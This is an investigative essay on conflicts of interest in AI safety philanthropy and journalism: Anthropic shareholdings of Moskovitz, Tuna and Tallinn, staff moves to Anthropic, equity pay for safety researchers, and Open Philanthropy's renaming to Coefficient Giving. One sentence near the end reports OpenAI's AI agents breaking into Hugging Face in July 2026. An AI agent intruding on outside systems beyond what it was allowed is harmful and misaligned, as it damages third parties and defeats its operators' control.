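| A reporter's spouse works for an AI company | The reporter may not cover that company but may cover its competitors | Any such article discloses the tie |
| Shares in companies Transformer covers, or AI funds | Staff may not own them | Nothing |
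| Broad index funds | Staff may own them | Nothing |
| Gifts from companies or sources | Staff may not accept anything worth more than about $50 | Nothing |
| A freelancer's conflicts | The freelancer must tell the editor | Whatever the editor decides to include |
| A reporter's friendships | None | Nothing |

Transformer bans ties that people can easily avoid, such as shares and expensive gifts, and discloses those they can't reasonably give up, such as a marriage. Its investment rule is stricter than Epoch's practice, since Epoch itself owns the kind of stocks that Transformer bars its staff from owning.

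Transformer explicitly exempts friendships from its disclosure rules. People in AI safety often know one another socially, and a reporter might well go easier on a friend than on a company in which she owned a few shares. But it is hard to define who counts as a friend, and reporters who cover a field for years inevitably become friendly with some of the people in it. A rule requiring reporters to declare every friend would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. Transformer could have taken a middle course and barred reporters from writing about close friends, as many editors would expect anyway.

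A second gap concerns funders' investments. Transformer discloses its funding when a story is about a funder, but the rule doesn't mention companies in which a funder has had a stake. An article about Anthropic could therefore follow the rule without telling readers that Transformer's main funder was set up by a couple who had invested in the company.

### Late disclosure and routine disclosure

Epoch lost trust first among the mathematicians, whose help it needed for future benchmarks. One LessWrong commenter predicted that people would stop trusting it altogether, but they didn't. *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists the front page of Epoch's benchmark collection as its most visited page that year. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $8.5 million three months after the apology. A supporter commenting on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* considered Epoch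 far better than any competitor at understanding developments in AI.

Visits and grants are weak evidence of confidence in Epoch, because people may use a source for lack of a better one and Open Philanthropy was already Epoch's main donor. Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI, provided stronger evidence in 2026 when it paid Epoch to test its AI mathematician on FrontierMath, even though OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's core problems. Google would have had little reason to do that if it thought Epoch favoured OpenAI. None of this shows that the apology or the new rules restored confidence, because Epoch's reputation for careful work may have survived without them.

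Tarbell was open about its donors but was still criticized, and the Washington Examiner took some of its information about them from Tarbell's own disclosures, much as Moskovitz would have predicted. But the newspaper could object only to who the donors were, while Epoch's critics could say that Epoch had misled the people who worked for it. Newsrooms have mostly kept working with Tarbell, though not only out of trust, since they get reporters at no cost. Its partners in 2026 include CBS News, NPR and USA Today.

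Semafor, Tani's employer, had taken on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the arrangement within weeks, before publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani credited other fellows with scoops but advised editors to think twice about the programme. He worried that public trust in the media was already at a record low, though he found no fault with the firewalls.

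## Open Philanthropy's founders and their ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in Anthropic gave them an interest in the success of a company that many of their grantees, including Epoch and Tarbell, study, rate or report on. They gave up the shares in early 2025, around the time a co-founder of Open Philanthropy joined Anthropic.

### The investment and the marriage

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and was also an observer on its board, according to Forbes. He had given money to OpenAI earlier, but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. In the New York Times article that Jacobine reposted, he said that he and Tuna "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing". Forbes reports that neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

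Whatever their motive, from 2021 until early 2025 the couple stood to make money if Anthropic did well, while their foundation funded much of the research and advocacy that might slow the company down.

Holden Karnofsky had older and more personal ties to Anthropic's founders. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario Amodei while the couple were engaged. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and both Amodeis worked there for part of that time.

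Karnofsky disclosed these ties. Open Philanthropy noted in its public write-up of its 2017 grant to OpenAI that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and was engaged to Daniela. In October 2023 he published an essay in favour of responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. In it, he said that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Readers needed to know this because Anthropic had published its own responsible scaling policy a month earlier.

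Recusal would have been much harder for him than disclosure. He could have left a grant that named Anthropic to a colleague, but almost any grant for AI policy or model testing could affect the company, and he helped set the strategy behind all of them. There is no clear public record of which decisions he stayed out of.

Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in stages, starting in 2023, when he took leave from running it to work on AI safety directly. He later returned as its director of AI strategy, and in 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman reported it in February, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile.

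Holden Karnofsky's conflict of interest at Open Philanthropy ended when he left, since he no longer advised the main funder of outside work on AI safety. He now works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a sensitive job because the policy can require the company to delay a profitable model. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, which keeps him out of his wife's direct line of management, but Kaplan co-founded Anthropic with her.

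The family has a large financial interest in such a decision even if the founders keep their promise to give away 80 percent of their shares. On the figures Pollard reported, the seven founders would still keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Nobody has shown that this affects Karnofsky's work. But now that he works for Anthropic, his interest in the company is more obvious to outsiders than it was when he worked for a foundation.

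### Joe Carlsmith and pay in shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. He had worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and came to lead a team that investigated how powerful AI might become and how badly it might go wrong. His new job was to help design Claude's character, including the document that sets out what the model should value and how it should behave.

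Carlsmith thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He supported efforts to prevent private companies from imposing such a risk on everyone. But he thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, and that he might do more good inside it. He negotiated the right to publish his own views without the company's approval, except on his work there.

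Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and one critic asked why Carlsmith would accept them. The critic argued that people who judge whether a model is safe to train or release should not stand to lose a fortune if they decide it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but planned to take the shares for the time being and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He wanted to be able to give money away, and acknowledged that he also cared about his own security, his freedom to choose later work and perhaps raising children.

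Another Anthropic employee defended taking shares, saying their value had never noticeably affected the employee's arguments for costly safety measures. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to trust such an assurance, but thought that friendships at work and the wish to keep a good job biased people far more than shares did.

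That may be true, and it suggests that giving up shares would not make an employee impartial. But it is a weak argument for keeping them, because a company can remove a financial stake far more easily than it can stop colleagues from influencing each other.

The two sides also disagreed about how shares affect credibility. A safety researcher who owns shares in their company can tell colleagues that a delay would cost them all money, including the researcher. The public gives the researcher less credit for speaking against a financial interest, because many people believe warnings about extinction help sell AI. Carlsmith's critics therefore had a stronger case where his job was to reassure the public than where it was to persuade his colleagues.

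Shares make up a large part of pay at AI companies, so safety researchers expected to refuse them would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some would switch to that work. Anthropic could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash. They would still depend on the company for a salary, but they would no longer lose a fortune by recommending that it stop. An individual employee can't arrange this alone, which is a good reason to direct the criticism at the company's pay policy more than at Carlsmith.

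He held shares partly because he might donate them, and some of his new colleagues have pledged much of their own shares to charity. Moskovitz and Tuna had the same reason for holding a much larger stake.

### The transfer in early 2025

Forbes reported that the couple had moved their stake in Anthropic, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a "non-profit vehicle". Tuna said they wanted to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

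These aims are in tension. The nonprofit has to keep the shares while they rise in order to earn a large return for charity, but it has to sell them, or at least transfer them to someone with no connection to AI safety grants, to remove the conflict of interest. The word "perception" also understates the problem, since the conflict was real.

Mike Levine, speaking for the couple, told The New York Times in November 2026 that they made the transfer to avoid personally profiting from selling the stock on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper wrote that the stake "would be worth billions of dollars today", which leaves open whether the nonprofit has kept all of it.

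If the transfer was an outright gift, Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from the Anthropic shares, because US law does not let donors take back a charitable gift or spend it on themselves. Nobody can fairly accuse him of trying to raise the value of his own shares when he asks the company to slow down. But his plea is also weaker evidence of his sincerity than it would be if he still owned them, because a charity would bear the loss if their price fell.

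The cost to the couple is harder to judge. Forbes put Moskovitz's remaining personal fortune at about $11 billion in November 2025, so $500 million was equal to less than 5 percent of it. The shares then rose a great deal, and he missed the gain. But he and Tuna had long said they would give away most of their wealth, and they have presumably given this part sooner than they otherwise would have.

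Moskovitz and Tuna also disclosed less than the British government did when Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares. They did not name the recipient of their shares or the people who control it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two gave up control of the shares or only the profit.

### Does Good Ventures own the shares?

In the September 2026 post that also attacked METR, Bass wrote that Moskovitz had put the Anthropic stock into Good Ventures Foundation, where it was worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the portfolio. If so, a personal conflict of interest has become an institutional one, because the couple can no longer spend the money on themselves, but the foundation, which funds much of AI safety, gains when Anthropic's value rises.

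Good Ventures Foundation would be an especially poor choice for ending the couple's control. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* show that in the year to June 2024, Tuna and Moskovitz were two of the foundation's three directors. Tuna was also its president, and Moskovitz was its secretary and treasurer.

Those returns can't confirm that it holds the shares, however, because the latest one in ProPublica's collection covers a period that ended several months before the transfer. The next return, for the year to June 2025, should show whether it does. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 shows that the form requires a schedule of corporate stock, and foundations must also name their large donors.

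Anthropic's prospectus is less likely to reveal a nonprofit's stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) drew on it to report that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 percent. American rules generally require a prospectus to name directors, senior executives, anyone selling shares in the offering, and owners of more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. A $500 million stake is about 0.8 percent of a company worth $60 billion, Anthropic's valuation in January 2025, so a nonprofit that held this much and sold none of it in the offering might not appear in the prospectus.

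One can roughly test the $7.7 billion figure by assuming that the stake's value grew at the same rate as Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, about 16 months after the transfer, and Pollard put the valuation at $1.5 trillion when trading began in November.

| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Value of the stake, if it grew in line |
|---|---|---|
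| January 2025 | $60 billion | $0.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | $8.0 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $12.5 billion |

The last two values in the table are too high because existing shareholders' fractions of Anthropic shrank each time it issued new shares. The November offering alone raised about $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner, or roughly 8 percent of the company's value. The starting point is also uncertain because Forbes did not say when it estimated the stake at $500 million. If the estimate dates from later in 2025, when the company was worth more, the couple's fraction was smaller and all the later values should be lower.

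Bass's number is therefore plausible for mid-2026, but anyone could have reached it by scaling up the Forbes estimate, so it is not independent evidence that Good Ventures holds the shares. It is also close to the $7.76 billion in total net assets that Good Ventures Foundation reported in June 2024, before the transfer. This may be a coincidence, but if Bass took his figure from the foundation's return, he mistook everything it owned for its Anthropic stock.

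His claim that the stock makes up most of the portfolio looks slightly exaggerated for the date he made it. Forbes reported that the foundation held about $10 billion in late 2025. If $500 million was Anthropic stock and the rest kept its value, a rise in the stock to $7.7 billion would have made it about 45 percent of the total. It could have passed half by the flotation. A foundation with this much money in one company would be taking a large risk, mainly because the share price rose so fast after it received the stock.

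American tax law gives some reason to suspect that the recipient was instead a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. Someone who gives private-company shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only what they paid for them, while giving them to a donor-advised fund can bring a deduction for their full market value. The couple already use such funds, according to Forbes, and the funds don't have to publish what each donor's account holds. Levine's refusal to name the recipient would also make more sense if no tax return would reveal it.

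A donor-advised fund would give the couple less legal control than their own foundation, because the charity that runs the account makes the final decision on grants, though in practice these charities nearly always follow the donor's advice. If the money eventually goes to the same AI safety groups, those groups still benefit from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

### What a fall in the price would cost

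If Bass is right about both the owner and the amount, a halving of Anthropic's share price would cost Good Ventures about $3.9 billion. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that the couple gave more than $600 million in 2025. At $600 million a year, the loss would equal about six and a half years of their giving to all causes.

A loss of this size gives the foundation's directors an unselfish interest in Anthropic's success. Forbes notes that the largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria and clean water. A director who thinks about what another billion dollars could do for sick children may find it harder to support a policy that would cut Anthropic's value than one who only wants the money for personal use.

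The more immediate effect would be a change in the minimum payout, rather than a six-year halt in grants. Private foundations must pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year. On $7.7 billion of shares, this comes to about $385 million a year, and it would fall to about $190 million if the share price halved. Good Ventures Foundation has been giving at around this minimum rate. Its charitable payments of $377 million in the year to June 2024 were a little under 5 percent of its assets at the end of that year. A higher share price could therefore raise its grants fairly quickly.

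Bass also argued that if Anthropic collapsed, many of the organisations that fund METR would collapse with it. His own figures don't support this for Good Ventures. If its Anthropic shares became worthless, the foundation would still have about $9.5 billion, enough to spend $600 million a year for nearly 16 years even without investment income. Moskovitz also has his personal fortune, and the foundation has often received large gifts, with contributions totalling $801 million in the year to June 2024 and $1.9 billion the year before.

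For most grantees, Anthropic's success affects how fast their funding grows, not whether they survive. Each would receive only a small part of any extra money. A researcher who softened a report to protect Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to benefit, because the report would have to move the price of a trillion-dollar company and some of the gain would then have to reach her employer. She might more realistically worry about annoying a donor who likes Anthropic, even one who owns no shares.

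The directors have a stronger incentive than the grantees, because they choose which critics of AI companies get money. Their past grants count somewhat in their favour. Granted AI, a service for people seeking grants, lists $5.2 million from Good Ventures to the Center for AI Safety in 2023, when Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic shares. The center's lobbying arm later sponsored SB 1047, which would have put legal duties on Anthropic and its rivals. It would be odd for a self-interested shareholder to support a bill that exposes the company to audits and lawsuits, though Bass could answer that regulation suits Anthropic. He offers no example of a grant that Good Ventures refused in order to protect its investment.

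### Selling, a blind trust or publishing the holding

A sale would have ended the conflict for both the couple and the nonprofit, and buyers existed well before the public offering. Mathews and Goldman report that Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, had invested $500 million in Anthropic and that its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers. If the estate could sell a holding of that size, Moskovitz and Tuna could probably have sold theirs.

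If the shares did rise from $500 million to $7.7 billion, selling them in early 2025 would have cost charity $7.2 billion, or 12 years of giving at the 2025 rate. Nobody knew this at the time, and the shares could have fallen. But the possibility of such large gains explains why people who want to give as much as possible are reluctant to sell AI shares, especially if they expect AI to transform the economy.

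By late 2026 the case for selling was much stronger. A charity that may have close to half its money in one company has good financial reasons to sell some of its shares, apart from any conflict of interest, and the flotation created a public market for them. The nonprofit may have to wait. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and early investors often face similar limits. The nonprofit could still announce a fixed schedule now, so that nobody could accuse it of timing its sales around a grant, a safety report or one of Moskovitz's public statements.

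Influence over the company is now a weak reason for a safety-minded investor to keep Anthropic shares, though it was a reasonable one in 2021, when Anthropic was small and Moskovitz could observe its board. Zinner explains that a single share held by the Anthropic founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. A holder with less than 1 percent of the stock can speak at a shareholders' meeting but cannot change who runs Anthropic.

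Moskovitz and Tuna could instead have used a blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they buy or sell. Politicians use these trusts so that they can't favour companies they own. A blind trust works badly when it starts with one famous asset, because the owner knows what is in it until the trustee has had time to sell it. It would have helped only if the trustee was free, and expected, to sell the shares. The couple would then not have had to decide when to sell, which is an awkward decision for a former board observer who may have seen confidential information.

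Publishing the holding would have been the easiest of the three options. The couple could name the nonprofit, list its directors, say how many Anthropic shares it owns and explain when it plans to sell them. This would leave the conflict in place, but it would let grantees disclose it accurately to their readers. At present, an organisation such as Epoch or Tarbell can truthfully report a grant from Coefficient Giving without knowing whether Anthropic shares helped pay for it.

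Moskovitz's preference for saying little has probably hurt him in this case. Without an explanation from him, Bass suggested the least flattering possibility, which Levine could have disproved in one sentence if the shares were somewhere else. If they are at Good Ventures, the foundation's tax returns will show it anyway.

### Jaan Tallinn and other donors with Anthropic shares

Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of the best-known donors to AI safety, all invested in Anthropic. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a profile for people who trade shares in private companies, lists Tallinn and Bankman-Fried among the company's notable investors. Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, led the 2021 funding round that Moskovitz joined. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported Lightcone.

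Tallinn may have a more direct conflict of interest than Moskovitz and Tuna now have. He is not known to have made a transfer like theirs, so he may still profit personally from his holding. Its size is not public. Like Moskovitz, he has supported slowing AI down. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

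Tallinn has less power over the field than Coefficient Giving. Tarbell, for example, could replace his 8 percent of its money far more easily than Coefficient Giving's 89 percent. A biased decision by Tallinn would also usually do less harm, because a group he turned down could still apply to Coefficient Giving, while a group that Coefficient Giving turned down would have no obvious substitute. This partly justifies critics' greater interest in Moskovitz, but it doesn't explain why Tallinn should disclose less.

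Adding Tallinn as a donor would therefore do little to make a Good Ventures grantee independent of Anthropic. It would protect the grantee if one funder lost interest, but both funders may become poorer if Anthropic's shares fall.

The flotation will strengthen this connection even if Good Ventures never owned Anthropic shares or has already sold them. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised gifts, and the company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Pollard. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation valuation, nearly ten times the holding that Bass attributes to Good Ventures.

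## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and takes on more donors

On 18 November 2025, a year before Anthropic went public, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and invited other donors to join its programmes. Adding donors is the usual remedy when a single funder decides whose views are heard in a field. But Coefficient did not present the change as a response to its critics, and some of the richest donors it might attract made their money at Anthropic.

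### Funds that other donors can join

Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it had turned its programmes, which covered more than a dozen causes, into funds that outsiders could support. It had already tried this model. In 2024 a donor who had independently decided to work on lead poisoning suggested a joint fund, and twelve philanthropic partners committed over $125 million to it. Another fund, for economic growth and scientific progress, opened in 2025 with $120 million. The fund for AI safety is called the Navigating Transformative AI Fund.

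When a donor pays into a fund, Coefficient's staff choose the grants, so the field gets more money but the same people decide who receives it. Donors who want to decide for themselves can ask for a "menu" of possible grants. Coefficient also draws up these menus in areas where it thinks "diversifying the funding landscape is especially important". That was the closest the announcement came to addressing the complaint that one donor dominates AI safety. Donors who use a menu can turn down a grant that Good Ventures would have made, but they are still choosing from options that Coefficient selected.

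Each fund's web page lists only the contributors who agree to be listed, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). An employee of an AI company could therefore help pay for research on that company without readers of the research knowing. The new website also replaces the central grants database with a set of featured grants for each fund, which probably makes it harder to add up what one grantee has received.

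The new donors got no seat on the board. Coefficient Giving lists the same four managers of the company that investigates and recommends grants as Open Philanthropy did before the renaming. Tuna, who chairs the board, and Moskovitz hold half the seats. The other two belong to Berger, the couple's chief executive, and Elie Hassenfeld, the chief executive of GiveWell, which the couple fund.

Hassenfeld's seat also creates a conflict of interest. GiveWell discloses that Tuna sits on its board too, and Pollard reported that Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. Two people therefore help govern both the donor and the recipient. But GiveWell lets Coefficient and Good Ventures cover no more than 20 percent of its own operating costs. Epoch, Tarbell and Horizon would have far exceeded such a limit.

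Almost everything else stayed the same. A staff member answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum under the announcement *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, and wrote "Nope" when asked whether Coefficient's relationship with effective altruism had changed. He said Good Ventures would keep increasing its giving and Coefficient would keep choosing causes in the same way. The one difference he expected was that the balance between causes may drift away from what Coefficient thinks best, because donors can now support one fund and ignore the rest.

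### The stated reason and the figures

Coefficient said it changed its name because it no longer worked mainly for one couple. For most of its history it had operated as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders still treated the two as the same organisation. A press release from Coefficient Giving (2025) described a move from one main partner to "multiple major donors". Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had always wanted other people to use the research, but in the early years the team was busy growing large enough to give away her and Moskovitz's money. She also said the name change was Berger's decision.

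The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and Smith's interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). The 2024 total is an estimate based on Berger's statement that giving rose by over 50 percent in 2025.

| Year | Total directed | From donors other than Good Ventures | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
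| 2024 | About $650 million | Over $100 million | About 15% |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | Over $200 million | About 20% |
| 2026 | On track for $2 billion | Not published | Unknown |

Other donors' contributions doubled in 2025, rising by about $100 million, while the couple's contributions through Good Ventures rose by $250 million, from about $550 million to about $800 million. Coefficient stopped describing itself as mainly the couple's organization that year, but about 80% of its money still came from them.

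Good Ventures' share of the 2026 funding may have risen or fallen, because Coefficient has not said how much of its enlarged commitment to GiveWell comes from Good Ventures. That commitment, which Coefficient called a one-off surge, makes up about half of the expected $2 billion, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

The totals for outside donations are misleading for AI safety, because most of the money has gone elsewhere. In November 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* reported that other donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice over about two years, mostly to global health. Four months later, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported a similar figure from Coefficient, Transformer's main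 funder. Coefficient said the money was "for global health and wellbeing causes" and did not mention any for AI.

Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Good Ventures paid for nearly all of that increase, unless other donors have given large sums to AI that Coefficient hasn't announced. The new structure had therefore made the least difference in AI safety, the field where critics had complained most about a single donor.

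In October 2025, a month before the renaming, Coefficient published a post calling for more funders of AI safety. It admitted to holding "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and asked others to correct its blind spots. Dominant funders rarely ask for competition, and the request is better evidence of concern about concentration than anything in the announcement of the new name.

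### Was the old name a liability?

One of the lesser reasons Coefficient gave for the change was that people kept mistaking it for other organisations. The staff member on the forum recalled meetings with journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI, and with potential grantees who thought they were talking to the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network of charities. The first mistake was more than a nuisance for an organisation that pays people to scrutinise OpenAI and once gave it $30 million. These examples are specific and believable, but OpenAI had been famous for three years by then, so confusion alone doesn't explain the timing of the change.

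Another reason for the change was that "open" was no longer accurate. When the organisation chose its name in 2014, it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote frankly about the possible drawbacks of the people it hired. Its communications director wrote in 2025 that this "radical transparency didn't scale well". This explanation is easier to believe because organisations rarely volunteer that they have become less transparent, and it fits with Moskovitz's decision in 2024 to explain less about his grants. Dropping the word made the name more accurate but gave outsiders no more information.

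A less flattering reading is that the old name had become a political burden, though the evidence is circumstantial. Politico had made Open Philanthropy well known in Washington in 2023, and Cruz had called it the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Wealthy donors might well prefer an adviser that a senator had not investigated. Smith writes that the organisation's ties to effective altruism helped make it a target for people in the industry who think fears about AI are overstated. Berger told him that the movement's label has "a lot of baggage at this point".

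The timing fits this reading but doesn't prove it. The review began after the communications director arrived in the summer of 2024, and the leadership debated a new name in February 2025, around the time Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic shares. But new communications directors often review an organisation's name, and money from other donors was growing quickly in the same months. Berger's remark about baggage came ten months after the renaming and was about effective altruism, not Open Philanthropy's name.

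The way Coefficient announced its new name also suggests that it wasn't trying to escape its past. It put its old name in the headline of the press release and promised to keep funding effective altruist groups. In its announcements, it didn't mention conflict-of-interest criticism, the couple's investment in Anthropic or the causes that Good Ventures had dropped the year before, although the dropped causes were an obvious reason for Coefficient's staff to want other donors. Coefficient didn't present the new name as a solution to the conflict, though critics can fairly say that it left the conflict unaddressed.

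On balance, the official explanation is the best supported, because the other donors joined before the organization changed its name. Political embarrassment may also have contributed to the decision, since it would have put off the donors Coefficient wanted to attract.

The new name did not end the criticism. By March 2026 Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The organization had spent about six months working with outside agencies on the renaming and lost some name recognition, and several readers on the forum found the new name nerdy or clunky. But the change did not require anyone to sell shares or turn away donors.

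### The money from Anthropic

The largest group of potential new donors works at Anthropic, which critics already associate with Coefficient. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. He reports that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, are likely to be the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes.

The table values Anthropic's promises at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November 2026. The share counts and estimates come from *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) and *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

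| Promise | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Each founder | Up to a year after flotation for most shares |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Employees, at least for their own shares | Spring 2027 for many |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | No timetable |

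The founders' pledge is the biggest and the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledge a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation scheme. For each share they pledge, the company adds three if they have worked there long enough and one if they are newer. A fairly small number of staff can therefore direct or trigger very large gifts.

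Anthropic's founders won't lose much influence over the company by giving shares away. Sataua explains that a founder keeps a say in how the founders' controlling share votes as long as he or she keeps 2 percent of the ordinary shares he or she held at the IPO. A founder could therefore donate 98 percent of those shares, giving up nearly all the profit, and still help run the company.

All these sums depend on the share price. Between the first day of trading and the following Monday, an estimate of the employees' and company's gifts fell from $156 billion to $144 billion, a drop larger than the total Coefficient has directed since 2014.

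The most cited projection came six months before the flotation. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff (2026), who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added the OpenAI Foundation's assets to the pledges of Anthropic's founders and employees. The total was roughly $370 billion, of which the foundation's stake made up about $220 billion. If donors gave away 10 percent of the total each year, they would give $37 billion. She noted that annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

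The 10 percent is the weakest part of the calculation. Berger debated it in July 2026 with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Asterisk disclosed that Coefficient helps fund the magazine. Reich said that even in earlier booms the wealthy tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. On $370 billion, 1.5 percent is about $5.6 billion, less than a sixth of Ransohoff's estimate. The 5 percent that private foundations must pay out would be $18.5 billion. Reich also saw a case for a higher figure, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to spend their money before then.

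Berger thought 10 percent was "not a crazy assumption", but stressed that everything depended on the value of two volatile companies. Two months later he told Smith that the new giving could reach "$40-ish billion" a year, as much as four or five Gates Foundations give but still less than a tenth of American philanthropy. But he had told the Asterisk audience that he expected new donors to defer to existing organisations such as Coefficient well under half the time, partly because the OpenAI Foundation would make its own decisions.

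If one percent of this $37 billion went to AI safety research, it would provide $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient gave to technical safety research in 2025.

### Would scrutiny depend on the share price?

TNW concluded from Berger's interview that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The article argued that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just when the case for checking them grew stronger.

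That depends on why the shares fell. If there had been a serious accident, investors would sell and outside investigators would clearly be needed, so the argument would hold. If the products had disappointed customers and progress had stalled, there would be less to investigate. In a boom the link even helps, because money for safety work grows as the systems become more powerful. Epoch gives a similar reason for investing in AI stocks.

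Donors and grantees can also solve the budget problem with ordinary precautions. Once a donor sells the shares and gives cash, a later fall in the share price doesn't reduce the gift. The grantee can save some of that cash for bad years. The risk is greatest before the donor has paid, so nonprofits have good reason not to hire people based on a pledge. Wild Animal Initiative's director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

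Cash still leaves the question of which groups get the money. Transformer quoted a prediction from the Effective Altruism Forum that donors in the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer itself guessed that groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible would do well, including those that test models or study how to align them. It expected little money to go to groups that want to halt the technology, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn of extinction from AI.

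This is still a forecast, because most of the money hasn't moved. Elmore's complaint about Coefficient can't confirm it. Coefficient may have turned PauseAI down to protect Anthropic, because it thought the group ineffective, or because it knew Good Ventures would not want to be associated with street protests. Outsiders can't tell which, since Coefficient rarely explains its refusals. The forecast is plausible because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. People who chose to work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company can build powerful AI safely, and they will naturally admire research that starts from the same belief.

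Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has acknowledged part of the difficulty, writing that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

The direction of the bias would also depend on which company was under review. Redwood Research received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. It was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's employees paid for that grant. If they funded the next one, a sceptic would worry that Redwood might be too gentle with Anthropic and too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

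Reich's advice to donors would make Coefficient's judgement matter even more. In his experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He advises them to give the money to an organisation like Coefficient that already has the staff. This is sensible for a busy engineer, but if a thousand engineers do it, the field gains donors without gaining any new decision-makers. Transformer made a similar point about Coefficient's appeal for more funders, who can correct its blind spots only if they don't let Coefficient choose for them.

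### What Coefficient's rules cover

When Smith brought up the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that Coefficient lacked the "personal stakes" others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He was right that Anthropic doesn't control Coefficient, which also shares many interests with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his senior colleagues. But half of his board had invested in Anthropic, and his predecessor at Coefficient is married to Anthropic's president, so his claims went further than the record supports.

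Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant financial interests and relationships, including those with relatives, close friends, mentors and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict. It can tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the case. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

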